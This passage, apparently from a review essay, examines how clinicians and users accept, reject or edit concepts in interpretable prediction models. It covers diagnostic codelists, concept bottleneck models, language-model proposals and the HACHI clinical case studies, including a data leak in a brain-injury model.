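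The doctors all chose "definitely include" for 44 of the 49 codes. The other five accounted for only 10 of the 13,091 episodes of breathlessness in the records. One of the five was "dyspnoea on exertion", even though dyspnoea is the medical word for shortness of breath and the doctors all chose "definitely include" for "short of breath on exertion". The scale also covered whether doctors would use the code, which may explain the difference.

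This agreement is encouraging, but the task was easy. The codes that obviously didn't fit were already gone, and the doctors ended up keeping all the rest, so the study hardly tested whether they would reject the same codes. Shortness of breath is also a narrower concept than anxiety.

Agreement looks much worse when separate research teams build whole lists. Kelly, MacRae and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Primary Care Diagnostic Codes Used to Define Health Conditions*, compared 45 lists for eight conditions from a public library. Four of the conditions show the range:

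| Condition | Lists | Codes per list | Different codes overall | Codes on every list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 9 | 88–135 | 187 | 61 | 0.51 |
| Asthma | 8 | 39–247 | 334 | 27 | below 0.25 |
| Hypertension | 8 | 19–130 | 145 | 0 | below 0.25 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 | 102–645 | 646 | 96 | below 0 |

Kappa for diabetes is negative even though two of the three lists are nearly the same, apparently because the calculation covers only codes that at least one team chose. For those 646 codes, the list sizes and overlaps give a kappa of about −0.15. If the teams had chosen from 10,000 codes and all left out the other 9,354, kappa would be about 0.34. A user who accepts or rejects proposals also sees codes that nobody would include, such as "other dyschromia", so kappa for such answers would depend heavily on how many irrelevant codes the program proposes.

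Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the teams had different purposes. *Value sets and the problem of redundancy in value set repositories* separates valid reasons for lists to differ, such as a study's requirements or local coding habits, from mistakes and arbitrary cutoffs. Kelly and colleagues also found likely mistakes, judging 10% of the codes either unrelated to the condition or too vague to tell. One was "cardiac asthma", which isn't asthma despite its name. Agreement was generally highest for codes that simply record a diagnosis and lowest for administrative ones, such as attendance at a clinic.

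### Mental health codes and second thoughts

General codes that fit several conditions are a particular problem in psychiatry. In *Defining Mental Health Conditions Within Primary Care Data* (Bazo‐Alvarez, Avgerinou and colleagues, 2024), three general practitioners and three psychiatrists sorted 2,007 codes, keeping 1,638 and placing them in 12 categories. They worked partly alone and partly in discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed before reaching a consensus.

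Meanwhile, a statistician grouped the codes by how they occurred together in the records of 497,649 people. After comparing the two classifications, the doctors changed their minds about 350 codes, most of which they had filed under "general mental health". The difficult cases included "seen by psychiatrist" and "crisis intervention". Like group psychotherapy in the interview, these codes suggest a serious condition without naming one.

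The doctors moved 47 of the general codes to the list for severe mental illness. Among 58,490 people who had received an antipsychotic, the original list identified 7,689 (13%) and the revised list 19,826 (34%). Bazo-Alvarez and colleagues treat this increase as evidence that the revision improved the list.

It may have been, but doctors also prescribe antipsychotics for other conditions, so a list can identify more patients who are prescribed them without identifying more people with severe mental illness. Lage and Doshi-Velez's users would also be tempted to accept codes that merely occur alongside the prescriptions. The study does show that clinicians can change many of their first answers when they see how codes occur together. The accept or reject method doesn't show users this information or ask about a code more than once.

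Aslam and colleagues use the term "boundary codes" for codes that suggest a condition but are not exclusive to it. Two clinicians vote on each boundary code, and a third decides if they disagree. The team marks these codes in the published list so that later users can see which entries were open to doubt. Lists made with Lage and Doshi-Velez's method have no such marks, so the diabetes codes under "overweight" look as certain as the code for obesity.

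### Proposals from language models

In the closest recent equivalent of accept or reject feedback, a language model proposed search terms. Lotspeich and colleagues wanted to use diagnoses to fill gaps in patient records. For example, if a patient had no blood pressure reading, a diagnosis of hypertension would show that their blood pressure was probably high. Clinicians had written 20 search terms for ten such measures. The researchers gave these to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for more, repeating the request in 20 separate chats. The resulting terms matched 514 diagnosis codes in the patients' records.

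Two clinicians then reviewed the codes independently, and 421 (82%) received at least one endorsement. They rejected "pulmonary hypertension", which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs and gives little information about ordinary blood pressure. They also rejected "diabetes insipidus", a disorder of the body's water balance that had matched the clinicians' own search term, "diabetes". The review therefore caught errors by people as well as by the model.

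The 82% figure counts every code that either clinician accepted, so it doesn't necessarily indicate strong approval. Both clinicians might have accepted the same 421 codes, or they might have accepted entirely different codes, averaging 41% each. Lotspeich and colleagues do not give the overlap in their account of the review, so the figure can't show how far two clinicians agree.

The review reduced the number of missing values recovered. In the 100 patients whose charts people had read, 413 values were missing. The chart readers recovered 49, the language model's unreviewed lists recovered 83 to 89, and the approved codes alone recovered 73. Rejecting about a fifth of the codes therefore removed 10 to 16 recovered values, but these counts don't show how many of those values were wrong.

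Human review seems worth the effort, because language models tend to include too much. In *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms*, Ye, Lee and colleagues (2026) had eight systems write database queries to find patients with type 2 diabetes. Given detailed information about a hospital's database, the systems found more than 90% of the patients who met a standard definition, but their precision, the share of selected patients who met that definition, was substantially lower.

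Language models do better on coarse distinctions. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, GPT-4 sorted 4,553 terms into mental and physical health, with a kappa of 0.77 against clinicians' judgements. The disagreements included "gunshot wound" and "chronic fatigue syndrome". A program could perhaps use such a model to filter out proposals like "other dyschromia" before the user sees them, but judging whether a code is "close enough" to anxiety requires a finer distinction than whether it concerns mental health.

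### Whether people accept too much

A machine's proposal may influence the person who judges it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with crowd workers who labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make these workers faster but did make them more confident, and the workers adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly.

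The same could happen with borderline codes. If the program proposes type 2 diabetes for "overweight", a psychiatrist may assume there is a good reason, when the program may have proposed the code only because it improves the prediction.

None of the codelist studies tested for this effect, because none had a comparison group that judged the same codes without a machine's suggestion. A simple experiment could test for it by having two groups of psychiatrists judge the same codes. One group would hear that a program had selected the codes for anxiety, and the other that they came from an alphabetical list. If the first group accepted more of the borderline codes, the difference would measure how much the suggestion influenced them. The researchers could also mix in codes that plainly do not belong, to check whether people are still reading carefully after twenty proposals.

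Choices that look sensible one at a time can also harm the whole model. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) examined this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. People added and removed features in a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and saw how the model changed. On average, their changes did not improve the model and sometimes made it worse on new texts, because people had adapted it too closely to the examples they were looking at.

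Lage and Doshi-Velez's users are less likely to overfit, because they judge what a code means and leave the search for accuracy to the program. The program could still overfit, and the interview paper can't show whether it did because it plots only training accuracy. But in the simulated tests, accepting every proposal gave higher accuracy on new cases than accepting only correct ones, so overfitting was probably not severe. The greater danger is that a concept drifts, as "overweight" did. Wu, Weld and Heer measured accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

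### Allowing people to be unsure

Forcing a yes or no hides the difference between an easy decision and a borderline one. Katherine Collins and colleagues studied this for concept values in individual cases in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023). They asked people to relabel the attributes in bird photographs and say how certain they were. Concept models trained on definite labels had trouble with uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped somewhat.

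Participants in these studies judged whether a concept applied to an image, so the results don't transfer directly to questions about codes. A participant may be unsure because a bird's wing is out of view, and a better photograph would resolve that. A psychiatrist who hesitates over group psychotherapy can see the code but is unsure whether the concept includes it.

To handle this second kind of doubt, a researcher can use Watson and colleagues' three-point scale to run the analysis twice, once with all the codes and once without those that anyone doubted. For the interview model, this would mean fitting the prediction rule, f, with and without the diabetes codes under "overweight". If the weight of −0.231 barely changed, the psychiatrist's hesitation would not matter for this prediction. If it moved towards zero, that would show the diabetes codes were responsible for much of the effect.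 The second fit is quick and needs no further answers from the user, as long as the tool has recorded which answers were uncertain.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

This effort is worthwhile only if people can do some task better with a model stated in concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with concept bottleneck models in two studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

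In the first study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave its own diagnosis along with clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change the concept values with sliders. The model was right on 70% of these images, and the participants were right 78.3% of the time. Nobody made diagnoses without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

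The study gives some evidence about how people respond to a model's suggestions. Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 77.5% of cases. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed in about 61% (0.7 × 0.783 + 0.3 × 0.217). Either the model's diagnoses influenced the participants, or the same images were hard for both.

Agreement was higher when participants left the concepts alone (81.8%) than when they changed some (65.6%). Furby and colleagues conclude that a lack of intervention led to too much trust. The reverse is just as plausible, because people have more reason to adjust the concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis.

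Changing the concepts in this study often made the concept values more accurate, but it did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Koh and colleagues had found large gains in accuracy when they replaced predicted concepts with true values from the data set. The dermatology participants chose which concepts to change, and they made many of their changes to see how the model would react. They also tended to adjust concepts that had little influence on the diagnosis, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered it.

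In the second study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Furby and colleagues divided them into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model's accuracy and in how much of its reasoning they saw. With an accurate model, players made the best move 84.6% of the time if they saw only its advice and 91.0% if they also saw its concepts, such as the total value of their cards. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%.

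Overall, this advantage for concepts was statistically significant only in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042). A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give roughly 0.08. Players who also had sliders did no better than those who only saw the concepts, and with the accurate model they did worse, at about 84% to 87%. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

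### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with a clearer result (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*). They analysed the answers of 705 online participants across two tasks. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. Some of the model's six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest.

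Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten, and participants received no feedback on their answers. The table shows how often they were right:

| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
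| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

A person who always copied the model would have scored 80%. People who saw concepts scored slightly higher, but they did not do significantly better overall in either task than people who saw only the label.

Concepts helped most clearly in the fraud task, on emails the model misclassified. Participants who saw only the model's label classified 55% of those emails correctly, while those who also saw fixed concepts classified 68% correctly. The concepts seem to have given people a reason to disagree with the model. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind for the sparrows.

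Participants made little use of the option to change concepts. About a third of those who had it never changed a concept in either task. Participants changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in the emails and 33% of those in the sparrow pictures, compared with 9% and 5% of the correct ones, so they could tell errors from correct values to some extent but left most errors in place. Excluding the people who never changed anything would raise the share of wrong concepts changed only to about a third for the emails and half for the pictures.

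These figures probably underestimate how many errors people would reject in Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, where the user must answer every proposal. A participant who left "striped chest" switched on may never have considered it. The result is more relevant to systems that show finished concepts and rely on people to object.

Participants who chose to adjust concepts reached 86% accuracy on the sparrows, significantly better than the 79% of people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). But people who choose to adjust concepts may also look at the birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that participants who made the same choice in the email task showed no improvement. This makes carefulness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar emails.

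They conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard and can easily recognise the concepts. The two tasks differed in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A psychiatrist's situation falls between the two tasks. Predicting who will receive an antipsychotic is hard, as the sparrow task was for its participants, but anxiety is as open to interpretation as "time pressure" in an email.

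In both papers, the concepts came from a neural network, and the participants had no part in defining them. A psychiatrist who built the anxiety list knows which codes it contains, so they might spot a wrong value faster or trust the concept too much. To find out, researchers would have to give some clinicians lists they had built themselves and others lists built by a colleague, and compare how often each group noticed the model's mistakes.

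## Accepting or rejecting whole concepts

The psychiatrist who tried Lage and Doshi-Velez's method built her anxiety concept one code at a time. In many later systems, a machine supplies the finished concept and a person decides only whether the model should use it. This takes fewer decisions, since one answer settles a concept that would otherwise need ten proposals. It also works for photographs and clinical notes. A photograph's raw features are pixels, and a person can't tell whether a single pixel belongs under "beach".

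A user who accepts or rejects whole concepts no longer has a list of codes to check entry by entry. Accepting lorazepam for anxiety helps to define the concept, but accepting a finished concept called "anxiety" only allows the prediction rule, f, to use it. The user still doesn't know whether the machine applies that concept to anxious patients.

### Removing concepts from an image model

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023), users edit a model by deleting concepts. The method starts from an existing image classifier, which represents each picture as a vector v, a long row of numbers. Each concept, such as stripes, gets a vector c of its own. The researchers find c by separating pictures with stripes from pictures without them, or they take the vector that CLIP, a model that handles pictures and text together, assigns to the word "stripes". A picture's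 score for the concept is

score = (v · c) / ‖c‖²

which is high if v points in the direction of c. A sparse linear model predicts the class from these scores, and a user removes a concept from a class by setting its weight to zero.

Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited such models in nine tasks. Each training set contained a misleading coincidence. For instance, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards had no cats. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those they thought would not generalise. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per task in 34 seconds.

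Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. A program that chose removals using the test results reached 74.0%, so the participants got most of the available benefit without knowing what the coincidence was. Individual edits were less reliable, as only 8 of the 30 participants improved the model in all nine tasks.

Some post-hoc models predict worse than the original classifier, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid with a second predictor that works directly from v. The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy but weakens the user's veto, because the second predictor can still pick up a deleted concept. When the researchers deleted a concept they knew was misleading and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy rose by 9.3 points in the plain model and by 5.8 in the hybrid.

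### Why deletion may not be enough

A deleted concept's influence can also survive in a model without a second predictor, because other concepts carry some of the same information. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, show this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A post-hoc model recognised waterbirds partly by "beach" and "sea", and land birds partly by "forest" and "tree". After users removed such concepts and the researchers retrained the model in the ordinary way, "water" and "bamboo" took their place.

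A second problem is that deleting the background concepts may leave the model with only weak evidence for the class. If the background predicts the class well in training, the model may learn little about beaks.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concepts to change the training data, in three steps:

1. It scores every training picture on the deleted concepts, which shows, for example, how strongly each picture suggests a beach.
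2. It gives more weight to pictures that break the coincidence, such as a waterbird in a forest.
3. It adds pieces of the deleted concepts to pictures that follow the coincidence. A waterbird on water might get a patch of bamboo, while its label stays the same.

For the second step, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that backgrounds and birds no longer go together. It trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of concept scores and labels from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture gets the weight

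u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose there are 500 waterbirds and 500 land birds, and 95% of each appear against the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. The 25 waterbirds on land now have the same total weight as the 475 on water, and the background no longer helps to predict the class.

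Six computer science graduate students removed concepts from two kinds of model on two data sets. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. PIP-Net is a network whose concepts are recurring image patches, which users judge from ten examples each. The post-hoc model's concepts are words. The table shows accuracy on the group of pictures that each model handles worst:

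| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, which leaves it more to use after deletion than the post-hoc model, which has only 10 to 30. CBDebug did best in all four columns, though its post-hoc Waterbirds result had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. Reweighting without the added patches did slightly better on post-hoc Waterbirds, at 55.6%.

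The students often disagreed about the post-hoc model's concepts, which were given as words. Two people judged each trained model, and their average agreement was 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net's patches, but only 51.4% and 44.8% for the words. If these figures are the share of concepts on which both people gave the same answer, two people answering at random would agree on the words about as often. Ten example patches show whether the model responds to feathers or leaves, which is unclear from a word such as "green".

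Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to judge the concepts in words. With its answers, CBDebug reached 58.3% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 87.5% in MetaShift, close to the results with people. They used the same judge for two more data sets. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue is gender, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images with distractions such as rulers and ink marks, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

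A language model can replace the user here because anyone knows that a beach is not part of a bird. It is harder to decide whether group psychotherapy belongs under anxiety, and the answer depends on whose concept of anxiety the model is meant to match.

Retraining also takes computing time. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to remove concepts, concept labels or training cases without retraining from scratch. This makes deletion faster, but other concepts can still act as proxies for the deleted one.

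### Judging labelling rules

Users can also judge complete rules instead of concepts. In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020), each rule labels some cases and leaves the rest unlabeled. For example, one rule labels any post containing the word "launch" as being about space, and is right about 70% of the time. The program generates many candidate rules from the vocabulary, and a person marks each one it proposes as useful (right more often than chance) or not. The program uses these answers to predict which other rules the person would approve, much like Lage and Doshi-Velez's acceptance score. A statistical model then combines the rules' labels, and a classifier is trained on the combined labels.

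This standard is easier to meet than the one for a list of codes. If 200 of 300 patients on lorazepam are anxious, "lorazepam means anxious" is a useful rule, but adding lorazepam to a list where any one code is enough would wrongly label 100 patients. Boecking and colleagues also derive how to trade accuracy against coverage. A rule that is right with probability α and applies to a share l of the cases is worth about (2α − 1)l. A rule that is 70% accurate and covers 10% of cases scores higher (0.04) than one that is 90% accurate and covers 2% (0.016).

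Nine people with a computer science background judged rules for classifying product and film reviews as positive or negative. They could look at four example texts for each rule and could answer "unsure". The final model used only rules that a person had approved. After about 100 answers, the classifiers performed nearly as well as those built with a simulated user who knew each rule's true accuracy.

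The study also measured whether judging features takes less time than labelling cases, which Lage and Doshi-Velez had only assumed. For film reviews, people took an average of 6.0 seconds to judge a rule and 24.3 seconds to label a review. Matching the result of 200 rule answers took more than 1,000 labelled reviews, or almost seven hours of labelling compared with 20 minutes of judging rules. For product reviews, it took about 600 labels, or an hour and three quarters compared with 28 minutes. The comparison favours case labelling, because the simulation used correct labels, while people mislabelled about 9% of the film reviews. However, the advantage of judging features may be smaller for psychiatric codes, because single words reveal the tone of a review unusually well.

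A later paper, *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024), combines the two kinds of question by having people judge both rules and single cases. Some of the rules use a language model's predictions. For example, one rule labels a restaurant review negative if the model fills the gap in "Overall, the experience is …" with "terrible", even if the reviewer never uses that word. Asking about both was more effective than asking about cases alone, even when a rule took up to nine times as much effort to judge as a case.

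Both systems use the approved rules only to produce training labels. The classifier trained on those labels can be opaque, so a user who has approved every rule may still be unable to interpret the final model.

### Advice to an opaque model

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets users correct an opaque model in readable terms. Its paper recommender represents each paper as a vector of numbers that nobody can interpret. A second, simpler model approximates the recommendations using words and two-word phrases, and the system shows four of these terms under each paper. If a user gives the term "agents" a thumbs-up, the system finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent, averages their vectors into one artificial paper, labels it as liked and retrains the recommender.

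The user's answer becomes one more training example, which other examples can outweigh. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, by contrast, a code that the psychiatrist rejects for anxiety can never activate that concept.

Twenty-one people used the recommender with and without this kind of advice. All of them felt more in control with it, and 17 trusted it more. But when they rated the recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly. The version without advice also lacked the explanatory terms, so the terms alone may account for some of the added trust.

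In a simulation with 20 image classifiers, each trained on two pictures, advice on image regions raised accuracy by 9.3 points, and two more labelled pictures raised it by 8.2. With ten training pictures, the gains shrank to 0.6 and 0.9 points. Advice seems to help most when there are too few training examples to rule out coincidences.

Lee and colleagues also noticed that accepting a term could crowd out new questions. Once a user approved "fairness", papers on fairness rose to the top and the program explained them with the same word. To keep the feedback useful, Lee and colleagues had to deliberately choose less important terms. Lage and Doshi-Velez's program never repeats a proposal for the same concept, but its preference for codes like the accepted ones can similarly narrow the choice.

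### Concepts as questions

In BC-LLM, a system from *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), a concept is usually a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" A language model proposes the questions and answers them for each patient's notes, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the answers.

A statistical test takes the place of the user. The program drops one question at a time and gives the language model a summary of half the data, from which it proposes replacements. It then compares the old and new questions on the other half. In the simplest version, it accepts the new question with probability

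min(1, L_new / L_old)

where L is the probability that the regression assigns to the outcomes in that half. A question that predicts better always gets in, and a slightly worse one sometimes does, which keeps the search from settling too early.

Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data this procedure converges on the most predictive questions, even if the language model's proposals reflect poor prior knowledge. The proof doesn't cover whether those questions match anyone's own concepts. Four clinicians judged this afterwards for concepts used to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. They rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, and the alternatives' at 2.1 or lower. Adding four questions about the notes to the hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64.

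### HACHI and the kidney-injury model

HACHI, described in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), puts people back into this process. In each round, a language model searches for a fixed number of questions much as in BC-LLM, but keeps a new question only if it improves the AUC on validation data. Clinicians and data scientists then review a web page that shows the questions, the answers for each patient's notes and the patients the prediction model got wrong. They discuss what should change, and the data scientists turn their comments into new instructions or code. The two case studies took three and four rounds, with one to two hours of review per round.

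The first model predicts which adults will develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. It uses ten questions about the anaesthetist's notes from before the operation. The data covered 800 patients with the injury and 800 without.

The first round reached an AUC of only 0.60. The team noticed that the instructions had mentioned only the patient's characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. They asked for surgical risks and more specific concepts, and the anaesthetist suggested examples. The second round produced questions about exploratory abdominal surgery, blood transfusion and minimally invasive procedures, and the AUC rose to 0.70.

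Some questions were still too vague for two clinicians to answer the same way. For the third round, the team required definitions with examples, such as "major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500mL" for high-risk surgery. They also asked the program to consider medications. The AUC rose to 0.73.

On patients from a later period, the three models scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The large improvement from the surgical questions therefore lasted, but the gain from the last round disappeared. Precise definitions may still be worthwhile, because clinicians can apply them more consistently. For comparison, an established risk score reached 0.64 to 0.66 on the original patients. A model with 30 concepts from a single round of machine brainstorming scored 0.70 on the original patients and 0.67 on the later ones.

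### The leak in the brain-injury model

The second model predicts whether a child who comes to the emergency department after a head injury has a traumatic brain injury. Doctors want to identify the children who have one without exposing the others to radiation from a CT scan. The model uses five questions. The data initially contained 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without.

| Round | AUC | Problem the team found | Response |
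|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question revealed the diagnosis, and another concerned the note instead of the child | Remove children with earlier scan results, and require questions about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on a test of consciousness raised the predicted risk | Require each weight to have the medically expected sign |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other | Give both campuses equal weight |
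| 4 | 0.91 | The campuses still differed, at 0.93 and 0.80 | Stop |

The first round looked excellent, but one of its five concepts was "brain bleed". Doctors usually learn of a bleed from a scan, and the model is supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan. The team found that many children had come from another hospital, where a scan had already shown the injury. This is data leakage, which means that the training data include information that the model would not have when making a real prediction. Excluding the children with earlier results left 304 of the 400 cases.

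The team could spot the leak because the concept had a readable name and the clinicians knew when doctors find out about bleeds. With a black-box model that had the same AUC, they would have had much less reason to look for it.

The response to the second problem is more debatable. A weight with an unexpected sign can be a warning that a concept doesn't mean what its name suggests. If the program is allowed to choose only concepts with the expected sign, that warning disappears even if the cause remains. The expected signs also came from the language model, not the clinicians.

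The final model's inputs are loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and a normal gait. It predicted better than the established PECARN rule, which had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes. Both of HACHI's case studies used past records from a single medical centre. *Human-AI Co-Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models*, a summary of the work for hospital managers, cautions against treating the models as ready for use.

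### What an instruction can do that a veto cannot

A user with only a veto could have rejected "brain bleed", but the transferred children would have stayed in the data. The program could then have found another question that identified them, such as whether the child had arrived from another hospital. Enouen and Galhotra's models replaced "sea" with "water" in the same way. The team could remove the cause because it could give feedback on more than the concepts it was shown.

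The kidney team also could not have requested surgical risks with only a veto. Rejecting ten patient characteristics in a row would not direct the program to features of the operation. A user who finds "high-risk surgery" too vague also can't request a sharper definition by accepting or rejecting it. Not all of these changes were instructions to the language model, though. Excluding patients and reweighting the campuses required changes to the data and code, so clinicians using HACHI without data scientists would have had less control.

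A veto is more dependable, however, because a rejected code stays off the list. A language model may follow an instruction only partly, and each new round can introduce concepts that nobody has seen. HACHI also takes more time. If all four members of the kidney team attended every review, they spent 12 to 24 person-hours, whereas the 40 proposals in Lage and Doshi-Velez's psychiatric test would take eight minutes at 12 seconds per answer.

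### Is a question as checkable as a list?

A well-written question can match a psychiatrist's concept more closely than a list of codes can. She could ask whether a note describes lasting anxiety rather than nerves before a procedure. The answer would then be no for the woman who took lorazepam before a brain scan, whereas the list would label her anxious. A question can also identify patients whose anxiety appears in the notes but never in a code. Anyone can check a single answer by reading the note.

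However, when a concept is defined by a question, the psychiatrist can't know exactly how the program will treat every future patient, the way she can with a list. She knows only what the language model is supposed to look for, and a different model may answer the same question differently.

These answers can be worse than human ones. In a test in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ChatGPT filled in the attributes of each bird species. A model trained on its answers identified 68.5% of birds correctly, against 74.3% with the original annotations. ChatGPT answered from the species alone, so it may do better when it has clinical notes to read. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems for treating such answers as certain, and proposes a way to measure their uncertainty and use it in training.

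HACHI's "head trauma" question was clear but misleading, because it actually separated documented injuries from suspected ones. The question seemed pointless, since every child in the data had come in with a head or brain injury. The team then looked at the language model's answers and found that about 5% of cases involved a suspected injury that nobody had witnessed, with no reliable history.

This matters because Feng and colleagues propose that clinicians answer the questions themselves once a model is in use. A clinician who suspects an unwitnessed fall might well answer yes where the language model answered no. The weights in f were fitted to the language model's answers, so they may not suit hers. The harm would be small for "head trauma", which has a weight of only 0.08, but a different answer for loss of consciousness, which has a weight of 1.58, changes the predicted odds almost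 fivefold.

Someone therefore has to compare the language model's answers with a clinician's on a sample of notes. If they disagree on more than 5% of notes, a sample of 59 has at least a 95% chance of including a disagreement. The brain-injury notes average 1,454 tokens (word fragments) per visit, or roughly 1,100 words, so reading 59 of them at 250 words a minute would take a little over four hours. The same reading would test all five questions. A list needs such a test too, but a user can check its entries before anyone opens a chart.

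Written definitions can regain some of this advantage if people review them in parts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a language model proposes changes to the definitions of categories for sorting texts. Experts see the old and new versions side by side and accept, reject or edit each part. For borderline cases, the proposed wording is only the model's guess at what the experts want, so their answers add information the model could not have found by itself.

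A definition that reads well can still give surprising results. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends showing experts how a criterion affects real cases while they can still change it. It also recommends that people state what they want before they see a machine's suggestion, so that the suggestion doesn't anchor their judgement. Following this advice, a psychiatrist would write her own question about anxiety first, see which patients change from yes to no when she rewords it, and only then accept the concept.
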